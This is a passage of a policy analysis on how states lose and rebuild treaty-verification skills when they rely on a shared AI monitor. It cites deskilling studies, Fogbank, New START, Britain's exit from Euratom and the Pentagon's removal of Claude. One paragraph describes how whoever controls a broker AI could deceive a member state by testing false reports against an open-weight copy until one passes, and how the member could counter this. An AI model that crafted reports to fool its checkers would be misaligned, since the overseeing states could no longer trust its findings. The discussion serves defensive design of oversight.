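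The evidence therefore leans against a large and lasting loss among experienced doctors. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the Polish result as a preliminary signal from one weakly designed study, but did not appraise the Norwegian trial in detail.

The Polish and Norwegian results may also be less contradictory than they look. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. The Polish doctors may have searched less carefully because they were used to the software's help, and might have recovered once it was gone. If analysts reacted the same way, a state's own checks would be weakest while it belonged to the shared monitor and would improve after it left.

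However, all the doctors in the colonoscopy studies still examined the whole bowel themselves. A shared monitor might instead examine every image first and pass on only the doubtful ones. Analysts would then see far fewer ordinary cases, and the studies cannot show how well those analysts would remember what an ordinary base looks like.

### Recruits who learn with AI

Veterans retire, so a programme's long-term capacity depends on what its recruits learn. Several recent experiments have tested how people learn a skill when AI can do much of the task for them.

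*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48 percent better in mathematics practice than those without it, but 17 percent worse in a later exam without AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a shorter experiment in which 354 adults solved fraction problems. Of these, 191 were randomly assigned an AI assistant that would give the answer on request. When they had to continue without it, they did worse than the other adults and gave up more readily.

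One study of professionals found a similar effect, but not every study has. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI scored 17 percent lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. But in a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

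How people used the assistant may explain much of the difference. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the gains went mainly to people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. Shen and Tamkin found a similar difference between engineers who engaged with the material and those who delegated the work. Participants in both studies chose how to use the assistant, so the more motivated ones may simply have chosen better ways to use it.

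*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items correctly per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Here too, participants chose whether to ask for help, so those who asked might have been slower anyway.

None of these experiments lasted long enough to show what happens over a career. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which proposes a way to test whether people get better at checking claims after AI has helped them, warns that the recent experiments alone do not establish lasting loss of skill. The experiments are more relevant to whether recruits acquire a skill at all. A verification service that gave recruits the shared monitor's answers from their first day could fill every post and still have fewer people each year who could work without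 the monitor.

### When the people who knew have gone

The recent history of American nuclear weapons includes a well-documented case of an institution losing a skill. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, needed a material known as Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead that submarines carry. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes how the NNSA tried to resume making Fogbank.

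The United States produced Fogbank in the 1980s. By 2000, when the refurbishment programme began, almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left, and the agency had kept few records of the process. The production plant had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant was still standing.

NNSA recognised the risk and sensibly planned to build a new plant early enough for two years of trial production, experiment at the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute in case Fogbank proved too difficult. But it carried out each part badly. The new plant opened about a year late. Work at the pilot plant stopped after 2003, when the agency moved the money to other programmes, and resumed only in 2004. The agency abandoned the substitute at the start, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The Navy also preferred the original material,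 which had a track record in nuclear tests.

In March 2007 the agency found problems in its final batches of Fogbank. It launched an effort called "Code Blue" that made the material a priority across its laboratories and factories, but the effort failed. The first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late, and the problems cost $69 million. The agency spent $22 million of this on fixing production and $23 million on the substitute it had rejected seven years earlier. The other $24 million kept the assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining the skills of technicians who had no refurbished warheads to assemble.

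It is debatable how much of this was due to lost knowledge. GAO mostly criticised the agency's management, and calculated that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the delay in the programme. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which was opposing a senator's push for new weapons and facilities, thought poor planning had contributed at least as much as the shortage of trained people. But poor management and lost knowledge are hard to separate. The plant was the first new manufacturing facility at its site in 30 years, and GAO attributed the difficulties partly to a lack of recent experience in managing such projects.

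NNSA's overconfidence is the more worrying part for verification. The agency knew it had lost the knowledge and still underestimated how hard it would be to recover. A review of its previous warhead programme had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again". A government that had relied on a shared monitor for fifteen years could easily make the same mistake about its own inspectors, especially if it never tested them.

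Making Fogbank, a chemical material, is very different from interpreting evidence. Its production also stopped completely, so the comparison best fits specialised treaty work that a state might drop altogether, such as procedures for confirming that a covered object is not a warhead.

### Inspectors after New START

The closest case to the erosion of treaty-verification skills is happening now in the United States and Russia. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Schneider, a former Pentagon arms control official, writes that Russia refused to let American inspectors return in 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 (Schneider 2026). The treaty expired in February 2026.

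The inspectors' work had been highly specialised. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* notes that the negotiators had specified even the inspectors' equipment, down to flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape". The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Pentagon agency that carried out American inspections, also needed interpreters who could translate such details without a mistake. DTRA says it certified each interpreter only after a demanding selection and training process.

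An American inspector hired in 2021 could not have taken part in any New START inspection in Russia before the treaty expired. Mock inspections can preserve some of the skill, but a trainee cannot learn from them how Russian hosts behave or what has changed at a Russian base. Some of the older inspectors must also be nearing retirement. Wan and colleagues count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, and someone who became an inspector at 30 in 1995 would now be 61.

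The reference data have deteriorated too. The day before the treaty expired, a former US official told The Washington Times (2026) that Washington no longer received notifications, demonstrations or inspections from Russia. American findings were already less certain by then. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the US government judged in its compliance report for 2024 that Russia was probably close to the limit on deployed warheads for much of the year and may have slightly exceeded it at times. American satellites were still working, but without inspectors to count the warheads on individual missiles, the government could not tell whether Russia had kept to the treaty's central limit. Morić and Korda expect the loss of such information to encourage both militaries to plan for the worst case.

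The most useful figures for judging how far the inspectorates themselves have declined would be the number of certified inspectors and interpreters in 2019 and 2026, the share who have ever inspected a base on the other side, and the time and money each government still spends on training them. At the assumed loss of 15 percent a year, an inspectorate without upkeep would have had 38 percent of its capacity left after six years, and one with half the necessary upkeep would have had 69 percent. These percentages illustrate only how much upkeep matters, and the true figures could lie well outside that range.

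The decline also had a different cause. The two countries lost access to each other's bases because their relations collapsed, and no shared monitor had taken over the work. Their mutual suspicion gives both governments a reason to keep some inspectors ready, and a trusted monitor that appeared to work would weaken that reason. But a government may see little point in training inspectors when no treaty lets it send them, whereas members of a shared monitor would still have an agreement to check.

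### Whether lost skills come back quickly

The figures for skill decay may exaggerate the problem, because people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed that relearning lists of syllables he had forgotten took him less time than learning them originally. An analyst who scored badly on her first day back might therefore be competent again within weeks.

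The gap before New START inspections gives this some support. The previous strategic arms treaty expired in December 2009, and New START inspections did not begin until April 2011. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ready to START Inspections* reported at the time that DTRA's inspectors had trained intensively for the past few months and were ready. The agency's director said they would need fewer inspections than before, partly because they already knew the Russian systems. The sixteen-month gap had apparently done little harm, since many of the experienced staff were still there.

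Relearning has this advantage only for people who once had the skill. The new staff who tried to make Fogbank had never made it, and the agency had few records to teach them from. The length of the gap matters partly because it determines how many experienced people remain. Most of them may still be available after two years, if only as consultants, but few will be after twenty.

Fogbank also shows that an institution can lose a skill without any individual forgetting it. Conversely, an organisation can keep a skill as its individuals get weaker if it compensates with written procedures, pairs of analysts who check each other, and software of its own. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 percent of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7 percent without it. That eight-point gain is larger than the six-point fall in unaided detection in Poland. A clinic sure of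 keeping its software might well find more adenomas than before, even if its doctors had become somewhat worse at finding them unaided.

A state could similarly give its analysts an AI system under its own control, trained and run separately from the shared monitor. The analysts might become less skilled at working without AI while the state's ability to check the monitor held steady or improved. But the state would still need people who could recognise when its own system was wrong. The experiments with students and software engineers give some reason to doubt that recruits who had always worked with such a system would learn to do this.

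## How long it takes to rebuild

To rebuild its own verification capacity, a government has to hire and train people, obtain equipment and legal powers, and make sure the results are sound. Britain did much of this between 2017 and 2020, as it left Euratom, the European body whose inspectors had checked its civil nuclear material.

### What Britain had to replace

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, applies nuclear safeguards across the European Union. Safeguards are the accounts, reports and inspections used to check whether anyone has diverted civil nuclear material to weapons. Euratom's inspectors worked alongside the IAEA's in Britain but inspected more often and required more reports.

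When Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016, its Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulated the safety and security of nuclear sites, but in safeguards it only supported Euratom and the IAEA. Mina Golshan, who led ONR's Brexit preparations, told a House of Lords committee that ONR had done no contingency planning before the referendum because it was not clear then that leaving the EU would also mean leaving Euratom (Select Committee on the European Union, *The Office for Nuclear Regulation's Brexit preparedness*, 2018).

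Britain lacked most of what it needed to run safeguards alone. It had too few inspectors, no software for reporting the country's nuclear material to the IAEA, and no domestic law to replace Euratom's rules. Its safeguards agreement with the IAEA included Euratom as a party and would lapse when Britain left Euratom. It also needed new agreements with the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, which would not engage in nuclear trade with a country without safeguards.

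According to the UK Parliament's *Brexit*, a Lords report on energy security, Golshan said that ONR had 10 safeguards staff and needed another 12 to provide the required reports. ONR later said it had started with six, but the two counts may cover different staff or dates.

Parliament passed the Nuclear Safeguards Act in 2018, and the government made regulations under it the following year. These required companies, universities and other holders of nuclear material to keep accounts of it and report to ONR. Operators also had to submit a plan explaining how they controlled their material, a step Euratom had only recommended. ONR's inspectors gained powers to enter premises, order improvements and prosecute.

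Britain gave notice on 29 March 2017, and ONR took over on 31 December 2020, three years and nine months later. ONR had originally planned to be ready by March 2019, when Britain expected to leave. In a letter on the UK Parliament website, a minister later said that it had met that date for Britain's international obligations. But a transition period kept Euratom's inspectors at work until the end of 2020, so ONR's ability to cope after two years was never tested.

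### Inspectors, software and money

By July 2018, ONR had recruited 14 trainee inspectors. Golshan said it took 12 to 18 months to turn a specialist into an inspector. Critics claimed it took five years, which would have made the March 2019 deadline impossible to meet.

*The Nuclear Safeguards Bill may not protect the UK's nuclear industry*, a commentary by Smith for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, gives the longer figure without supporting evidence. Utility Week, a trade magazine, attributed the same claim to a senior Liberal Democrat in the House of Lords. ONR's estimate deserves more weight because it had trained inspectors for years, although it also had an interest in reassuring Parliament.

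The two estimates may partly describe different levels of skill. ONR's 12 to 18 months was the time it took to train an inspector for a warrant, the document that gives an inspector legal powers. Trainees studied the law and worked beside experienced inspectors, and Golshan said new inspectors would still have some support after receiving their warrants. Someone who can lawfully inspect a plant after 18 months may need several more years to recognise an unusual problem there.

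ONR's later experience gives this reading some support. A 2022 review of ONR quoted the regulator's admission that newer inspectors sometimes treated guidance as a checklist instead of applying its principles to each case. The admission was about ONR generally, and the review did not measure how long the problem lasted.

Training also took up the time of experienced inspectors, who had to teach the recruits on the job. Golshan called this challenging because the recruits were arriving quickly. ONR was prepared to bring in safety inspectors to help. A state that had let its last few experts retire could hire as many recruits and have nobody to train them.

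By October 2020, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) had exceeded its recruitment target and trained all the new staff, according to a minister's account that Wired-Gov (2020) reproduced. ONR's *UK meets its international obligations in ONR's first year* (2022) puts the enlarged safeguards team at 26 people, somewhat fewer than the 30 to 35 that ONR had earlier thought it might need to match Euratom.

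The software caused more visible trouble. ONR needed a system to convert operators' accounts of their nuclear material into reports for the IAEA. It missed a deadline for buying the system, and a leaked risk register described that milestone as "irretrievably lost". ONR then hired a contractor that had built similar systems elsewhere. ONR planned to finish the software by December 2018, run it alongside Euratom's for three months, and do the calculations by hand if the software failed.

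The transition period gave ONR much longer to test the system, and ONR delivered its first full submission to the IAEA in February 2021. *Regulating Compliance for Nuclear Materials Accountancy, Control and Safeguards in the UK* (Pendleton, Frears and colleagues, 2022) describes how ONR continued to develop the software throughout the first year. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025/26* (2026) records the release of version 6.

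The British business department (BEIS) estimated in *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018) that the transition would cost ONR about £28 million. Only about £10 million of this was for the first two years (£1.2 million, then £8.9 million), when ONR would be recruiting its first inspectors and buying the software. The rest was for the year from April 2019 (£10 million) and the nine months after that (£7.5 million), when the department assumed ONR would already be running a safeguards service.

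The department expected the new service to cost about £9.5 million a year, more than twice the roughly £4 million it estimated Britain contributed to Euratom's safeguards. Euratom spent an estimated £8.1 million a year on safeguards in Britain, about twice Britain's contribution. A finance ministry comparing only Britain's contribution with the cost of a separate national service would have had little reason to maintain one while Britain was still a member.

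### Whether Britain matched Euratom

The government's minimum standard was to meet Britain's obligations to the IAEA and its trading partners, and its higher standard was to match the coverage and effectiveness of Euratom's inspections. Golshan told MPs in October 2017 that ONR would not be able to match Euratom's standards on day one, according to a transcript republished by Parallel Parliament (2017). The government later set January 2021 as the target for matching them.

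Britain reached the lower standard on time. ONR met its reporting duties from the start of 2021, and the IAEA drew its usual conclusions about British material for 2021 and 2022.

It is much harder to say when Britain reached the higher standard. The energy department (DESNZ) concluded in its *Post Implementation Review 2019 Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2023) that the regulations had been "broadly successful" in meeting their objectives, which included matching Euratom. Of those who answered its questionnaire, 55 percent thought the regulations had been moderately successful in this and 33 percent very successful.

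This is fairly weak evidence. The department chose what it called a light-touch review, and sent the questionnaire to important nuclear operators and ONR itself. It did not give the number of replies, but its percentages are consistent with as few as nine. Operators know whether inspectors are competent and consistent, but are less able to judge whether inspectors would catch an operator that was hiding something.

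The department also found a shortage of common training for safeguards staff, and operators complained that the new control plans took up a lot of their time. The department did not test whether ONR would detect missing material as reliably as Euratom.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) reports that it still meets the lower standard, but it does not claim to match Euratom. According to its *Safeguards Annual Report 2025*, it made 20 on-site inspections that year, two of which found gaps that operators had to fix. It also assessed every accounting report it received, and the IAEA was satisfied that Britain was meeting its obligations. ONR was still helping the IAEA understand why records at British sites differed from the accounts ONR submitted, which it attributed to different reporting formats.

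Britain therefore had a working service within four years, but there is no firm date for when it matched the old one. The government's review suggests that the two were roughly comparable by around 2023. This distinction could matter for a state leaving an AI broker, because officials might announce that national verification was working again well before it could detect everything the shared monitor had detected.

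### Why Britain had it easier

Britain had years of notice, and Euratom's inspectors kept working until the day ONR took over. The business department expected British trainees to be able to shadow those inspectors, and ONR's staff went to Luxembourg to discuss the technical details of the handover. A state that left an AI broker during a dispute might immediately lose access to the broker's findings, and could hardly expect the broker's host to train replacement staff.

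ONR was also an established regulator with hundreds of technical specialists, its own training academy and long experience of British nuclear sites. Golshan said that ONR did not need Euratom's measuring and monitoring equipment because its safety and security work gave it information that Euratom did not have. ONR's safety inspections already examined the systems a site depends on, and ONR adapted this type of inspection for safeguards (Office for Nuclear Regulation, 2021).

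The IAEA also continued its own inspections rather than relying only on ONR's reports, but these covered only part of the industry. In 2025 it inspected four facilities at two sites, while ONR was responsible for 67 accounting areas and more than 130 smaller holders of nuclear material.

Most importantly, Britain was checking organisations on its own territory. It could require them to keep records and admit inspectors, and they had good reason to cooperate because the nuclear industry depended on trade that safeguards made possible. A state usually needs its verification capacity to check another government, which it cannot prosecute and which may be trying to deceive its inspectors. Britain's experience is a useful guide to recruitment, training and software, but it cannot show how quickly a state could regain the ability to catch a rival cheating.

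Four years is not necessarily the minimum either. The timetable depended on negotiations with the EU, and ONR might have moved faster in an emergency. The United States once put inspectors on a rival's territory in far less time.

### American inspectors within six months

In December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles. The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988 to carry out inspections under the treaty. The treaty entered into force on 1 June, and inspections began on 1 July. Over the next two months, American teams visited more than a hundred Soviet sites to check the numbers of missiles and launchers Moscow had declared.

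Much of the new agency's expertise already existed. The agency drew on Russian linguists, military officers who knew Soviet forces, and people who had served as attachés in Moscow or with the American liaison mission in East Germany. Its first director, Roland Lajoie, had done both. The intelligence services had been studying Soviet missiles for decades, so the inspectors could prepare knowing in detail what they were likely to find.

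The treaty also made the inspectors' task relatively simple. The Soviet Union had handed over lists of sites and missiles and agreed to let inspectors in. The treaty set out how much notice they had to give, what they could measure and which equipment they could bring, and they could practise these procedures at American bases first. Because the treaty banned the missiles completely, inspectors did not have to determine whether the Soviet Union had slightly more than a permitted number.

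It therefore took roughly six months to assemble existing experts into a new organisation and train them for a well-defined task. That is a reasonable estimate for a state that has kept such experts in related services. A state that had relied on a shared monitor for 15 years might have the budget and the legal authority but no comparable experts.

The comparison also shows why headcount is a poor measure of rebuild time. ONR needed only a few dozen people, and the hardest to replace would have been the experienced inspectors who trained the rest. A government could buy any missing desks, vehicles or computers within months. But if the country had only ten suitable instructors, offering higher salaries would mostly determine who employed them.

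### Iran's missing centrifuge records

Some losses are permanent, however much a government spends. The clearest recent example concerns Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for reactors or, at higher enrichment levels, for bombs.

Under Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, the IAEA monitored the workshops that made centrifuge parts as well as the plants where the centrifuges ran. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying these additional measures. The agency's cameras kept recording for a time, but Iran held on to the recordings. In June 2022 Iran had 27 cameras removed.

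Inspectors could still visit Iran's declared enrichment plants and count the installed centrifuges. But they no longer knew how many Iran had made, so they could not tell whether some had gone elsewhere. The IAEA concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the production and stock of centrifuges and some of their main parts.

The uncertainty grows the longer inspectors are absent. Suppose a country's workshops could make between 50 and 150 centrifuges a month, and inspectors see nothing for five years. The country could have made anywhere from 3,000 to 9,000. If inspectors return and find 5,000, between zero and 4,000 more may be hidden. Twice as many inspectors could count the 5,000 faster, but they still wouldn't know how many the workshops had made.

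The uncertainty grows with the length of the gap. After one year, the same workshops would have made between 600 and 1,800 centrifuges, a range of 1,200 machines, compared with 6,000 after five years. A state that took five years to restore its own monitoring would therefore face a harder problem than one that took a year, even if their inspectors were equally good.

The gap in Iran widened in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Just before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, not far below the level normally used in weapons. Inspectors then lost access to the bombed plants and could no longer confirm where the uranium was. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, inspectors had still not verified the stock, and the gap in the centrifuge record was five years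 old.

Investigators can sometimes repair part of such a record. After South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, it gave the IAEA extensive access to people, sites and old production records, which inspectors used to reconstruct much of what the programme had made. Iran could provide workshop accounts, purchase records and any surviving recordings. But inspectors would have to check whether these were complete and genuine, and bombing may have destroyed equipment they could have compared with the paperwork.

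A state that left a shared AI monitor would lack reference data if it had no copy of the underlying observations. Suppose the monitor had tracked a rival's missile launchers for ten years and given members only a yearly verdict. The departing state could start photographing the launchers immediately, but it couldn't compare the pictures with earlier observations. If another member or the broker's host kept the archive, the state might recover it through negotiation, but it couldn't recover observations that nobody had recorded.

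Iran's case differs from leaving an AI broker because Iran itself restricted the monitoring. A state that left a broker might still have rivals willing to let in other inspectors. The length of the gap in the record would then depend on how long it took to arrange their access.

### How much a national AI could restore

Britain spent more than a year training each inspector, but a state leaving an AI broker might be able to copy an analyst's skills much faster. It could download a capable model, run it on its own computers and use it to search images, accounts and messages. Thousands of copies could start work at the same time. If this worked well, the loss of human analysts described earlier would be much less of an obstacle to leaving.

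Open-weight models make the idea fairly plausible. Their developers release the trained parameters, so a government can run them without the developer's servers. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. That estimate is about a year old and based on general tests rather than treaty verification. Developers may also keep their strongest models private or stop releasing new ones. But if the lag stayed within a year, a state could still rebuild its capacity for analysis much faster than Britain trained its inspectors.

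The benefit would vary greatly between the parts of national verification capacity.

| Part | What AI could do quickly | What could still hold up the work |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Count objects, compare accounts and search large archives | Good test cases, and people who can judge the results |
| Sensors | Extract more from existing images and readings | Buying data, or building and launching equipment |
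| Access to sites | Plan inspections and help train inspectors | The other state's consent |
| Human sources | Translate reports and look for contradictions | Finding informants and earning their trust |
| Past records | Search what survives and estimate what is missing | Events that nobody observed or recorded |

If a state worked on all these parts at once, its rebuild time for a finding would equal that of the slowest part the finding required. Suppose, using invented figures, that analysis takes 18 months to rebuild with people and two months with AI, arranging a regular supply of satellite images takes six months, and regaining access to inspect a rival's bases takes three years. For a finding based only on images, AI would cut the rebuild time from 18 months to six. A finding that also required inspections would take three years with or without AI.

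The objection is therefore strongest for agreements that states can check from images or declared data. A system that counts bombers in commercial satellite pictures might be ready within months. The objection is weakest where the most valuable evidence comes from inside a building. For example, AI analysis could not have replaced New START's inspectors in counting the warheads on individual missiles.

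A government would also have to test its AI before relying on it. A modest claim, such as that the system catches more than half of all violations, might not take long to establish. If the system caught only half, it would have a 3 percent chance of catching five out of five realistic simulated violations, so catching all five would be decent evidence that it did better. To show with similar confidence that the system missed fewer than 5 percent, the government would need to see it catch about 60 out of 60.

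Running 60 tests could take an afternoon, but creating them might take much longer, because someone has to know what a well-hidden violation would look like. A state with old inspection records and experienced analysts could design convincing cases, but a state without them might test the system only on obvious violations and trust it because it caught those.

ONR's experience suggests that general AI tools do not remove the need for specialists, at least not immediately. It gave all its staff an AI assistant in 2025/26 and still listed a sector-wide skills shortage among its continuing challenges. But an office assistant is very different from a system built to verify nuclear accounts, and ONR did not publish a test of how much specialist work the assistant could do.

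### When the national AI is much weaker than the broker

Even a useful national AI might be far less capable than the broker it was supposed to check. Whether this mattered would depend on what the broker claimed.

Suppose the broker accuses a state of keeping three extra launchers at a particular base. Because the accusation names the base, the national AI could check it against satellite images, even if it could not have found such launchers on its own. Checking a specific claim is often much easier than discovering a violation. A weak system could therefore protect a state against some false accusations.

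A broker's report that a rival has no hidden launchers is harder to check, because the national AI has to search for them independently. Finding none would be reassuring only if the system would probably have found any that existed. If it would detect a hidden launcher just 10 percent of the time, a search that found nothing would be almost worthless as a check on the broker.

The difference in ability would matter less for simple tasks, such as counting aircraft, once both systems could do them almost perfectly. It would matter more when the broker interpreted ambiguous activity or proposed a settlement. Even with help from its own AI, a government might understand every term of a proposed deal but miss how several of them together would favour its rival five years later.

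Lack of access to evidence could be just as limiting. If the broker drew a conclusion from confidential data that a state cannot see, even an equally capable national AI could not reproduce it, and more computing power would not help.

Open-weight models have a further weakness if the broker, or whoever controls it, is trying to deceive a member. The deceiver could download the same model and test many versions of a false report until one passed. The member could make this harder by training its copy on secret data and changing its tests without notice. It could also use several different models, although they might share some blind spots.

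A weaker AI can still be useful if it has evidence the broker cannot alter. A state could have its system compare a random sample of the broker's findings with photographs from its own satellites, and have human inspectors investigate any disagreements. This could expose repeated errors about things the satellites can see, though it would not catch every subtle deception. To do this soon after leaving, the state would need to have kept its satellites, a source of reliable photographs from before it left, and a few people who could tell which system was right.

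## What leaving would cost

A state that left an AI broker would have to pay for new inspectors and software, and it would see less of what its rivals were doing while it rebuilt its own monitoring. It would also lose what its partners had given it under the arrangement, and they would be suspicious about why it had left.

### The parts of exit cost

The easiest cost to picture is that of rebuilding a state's own verification. Britain replaced Euratom's safeguards fairly cheaply, but a state that needed its own satellites might spend billions.

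While the state rebuilt its own verification, a rival could break the agreement with less risk of getting caught. The state might also misjudge a rival that was complying and waste money, for example by building missiles to match launchers that did not exist.

A state that left the broker could lose its rival's declarations and the broker's help in settling disputes. If leaving also ended the agreement, the state could lose the limits on weapons too.

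Leaving also arouses suspicion, because a state that planned to cheat would have good reason to leave first. Suppose the other members think there is a 10 percent chance that a state is planning to cheat. They also expect half of all would-be cheaters to leave in a given year, along with 5 percent of honest states, perhaps over money or a disputed finding. If the state then leaves, they should raise their estimate to about 53 percent. An honest state could lower that estimate by inviting inspectors or keeping its missiles in view of satellites, but this would take time, and its rivals might rearm or impose sanctions in the meantime.

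### A formula for exit cost

A simple formula combines these costs:

E = F + (1 − K)(R + T × v)

E is the exit cost and F is the value of the lost cooperation. K is again the share of its capacity that the state still has. R is the cost of rebuilding that capacity from nothing, T is the number of years this would take, and v is the yearly loss from poor verification. A state that has kept part of its capacity needs to rebuild only the missing share, 1 − K, so the cost and time of rebuilding fall in proportion. The formula has no separate term for suspicion, but sanctions or rearmament by rivals can be included in F, since they do not depend on K.

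Suppose that F and R are each $1 billion, T is five years and v is $1.5 billion a year. These values are invented.

| Capacity left | Lost cooperation | Rebuilding | Poor sight | Exit cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1.0bn | $0 | $0 | $1.0bn |
| 60% | $1.0bn | $0.4bn | $3.0bn | $4.4bn |
| 20% | $1.0bn | $0.8bn | $6.0bn | $7.8bn |
| 0% | $1.0bn | $1.0bn | $7.5bn | $9.5bn |

A state that leaves with its own verification capacity intact loses only the cooperation. A state with 20 percent of that capacity left also has to spend $0.8 billion on rebuilding, and four years of poor verification cost it another $6 billion.

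In the earlier model of decay, a state that did half the necessary upkeep for ten years kept 60 percent of its capacity instead of 20 percent. Here that would reduce the exit cost from $7.8 billion to $4.4 billion.

With 20 percent of capacity left, atrophy accounts for 87 percent of the exit cost in this example, but that share depends heavily on F. If leaving also ended an arms agreement worth $20 billion to the state, the exit cost would be $20 billion at full capacity and $26.8 billion at 20 percent. Atrophy would then account for about a quarter of the $26.8 billion.

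The formula also assumes that partly rebuilt capacity is of no use until the work is finished. That is realistic if every finding needs satellites, analysts and inspectors together. If sight instead improved steadily during the rebuild, and the yearly loss fell in step with the missing capacity, the total loss from poor sight would be

(1 − K)² × T × v ÷ 2.

At 20 percent capacity this comes to $2.4 billion instead of $6 billion, and the exit cost falls to $4.2 billion.

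### The terms that are hardest to estimate

Governments know roughly what inspectors and satellites cost, so they could estimate R fairly well. T is harder to estimate, although Britain's four years and the six months the United States took to assemble its INF inspectors give some idea of the range.

The yearly loss from poor sight, v, is much more uncertain. It depends on how likely a rival is to cheat, which may increase once the rival knows that the state can't see well. In the earlier budget example, an unnoticed violation cost a state $10 billion, so a v of $1.5 billion means that poor sight adds 15 percentage points to the yearly chance of such a violation. If it added only 3 points, the exit cost at 20 percent capacity would be $3 billion, and if it added 30 points, $13.8 billion. Officials who wanted to stay and those who wanted to leave could each pick a figure that suited them,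 and they would have little evidence to settle the matter.

F may be harder still, because it depends on what other governments do after the state leaves. They might keep to the agreement and continue exchanging data, or they might treat the departure as the end of the agreement. The state could ask them in advance, but they would have reason to exaggerate how badly they would react.

Advance notice can reduce the cost. If the state in the example could start rebuilding its own verification two years before it lost access to the broker, it would verify poorly for two years instead of four, and the exit cost would fall from $7.8 billion to $4.8 billion.

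Nobody has yet left an AI broker, but the US government has recently made two similar breaks. In 2025 it cut off intelligence that Ukraine relied on, and in 2026 it removed an AI model that its own military relied on.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Claude is an AI model made by the American company Anthropic. In late 2024 it became the first such model to pass the Pentagon's checks for use on classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Military staff used it mainly to turn large amounts of raw information into readable intelligence, and it had no connection to weapons. Much of this work took place in the Maven Smart System, a platform run by the technology company Palantir that combines satellite images, drone footage and other data. The work was fairly similar to the analysis a shared monitor would do.

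The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, stressed that it had worked proactively to supply the military and intelligence agencies. DW quotes him as accepting that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but arguing that AI can undermine democratic values in a few cases.

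The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides therefore disagreed more about whether a supplier could set limits on the military by contract than about what the military intended to do.

They also described the limits differently. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). If he was right, the restrictions went well beyond the two exceptions Anthropic described and would have affected most defence contractors.

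On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Shortly afterwards, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it, as Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported. But he let Anthropic keep serving the department for up to six months so that the department had time to change suppliers. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, so the military had to replace Anthropic's model while using it in a war.

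Anthropic sued, and two courts reached different conclusions. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly, and called the government's record "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). But the department had also designated the company under a second law, and in September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

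Part of the appeals court's reasoning could apply to an AI broker. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. The judges still found a risk, because Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. A broker's members might have the same concern about whoever trained and updated the broker.

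### How the military removed Claude

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping models was easy, but the Pentagon also had to disconnect Claude from each system that used it and get the replacement through security reviews. CNA's *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported that Palantir had built some of Maven's prompts and workflows with Anthropic's coding tool and would have to rebuild parts of its software. On 17 March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the products in use in Iran.

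Many users did not want to stop using Claude. In a Reuters report published by Air Force Times, staff and contractors said they considered it better than the alternatives, and a Pentagon technologist said some staff were deliberately slow to replace it. Users who switched would lose automated workflows and agents they had built. One official said staff were complying to protect their careers, and that in some cases they now used Excel to search data that Claude had searched for them.

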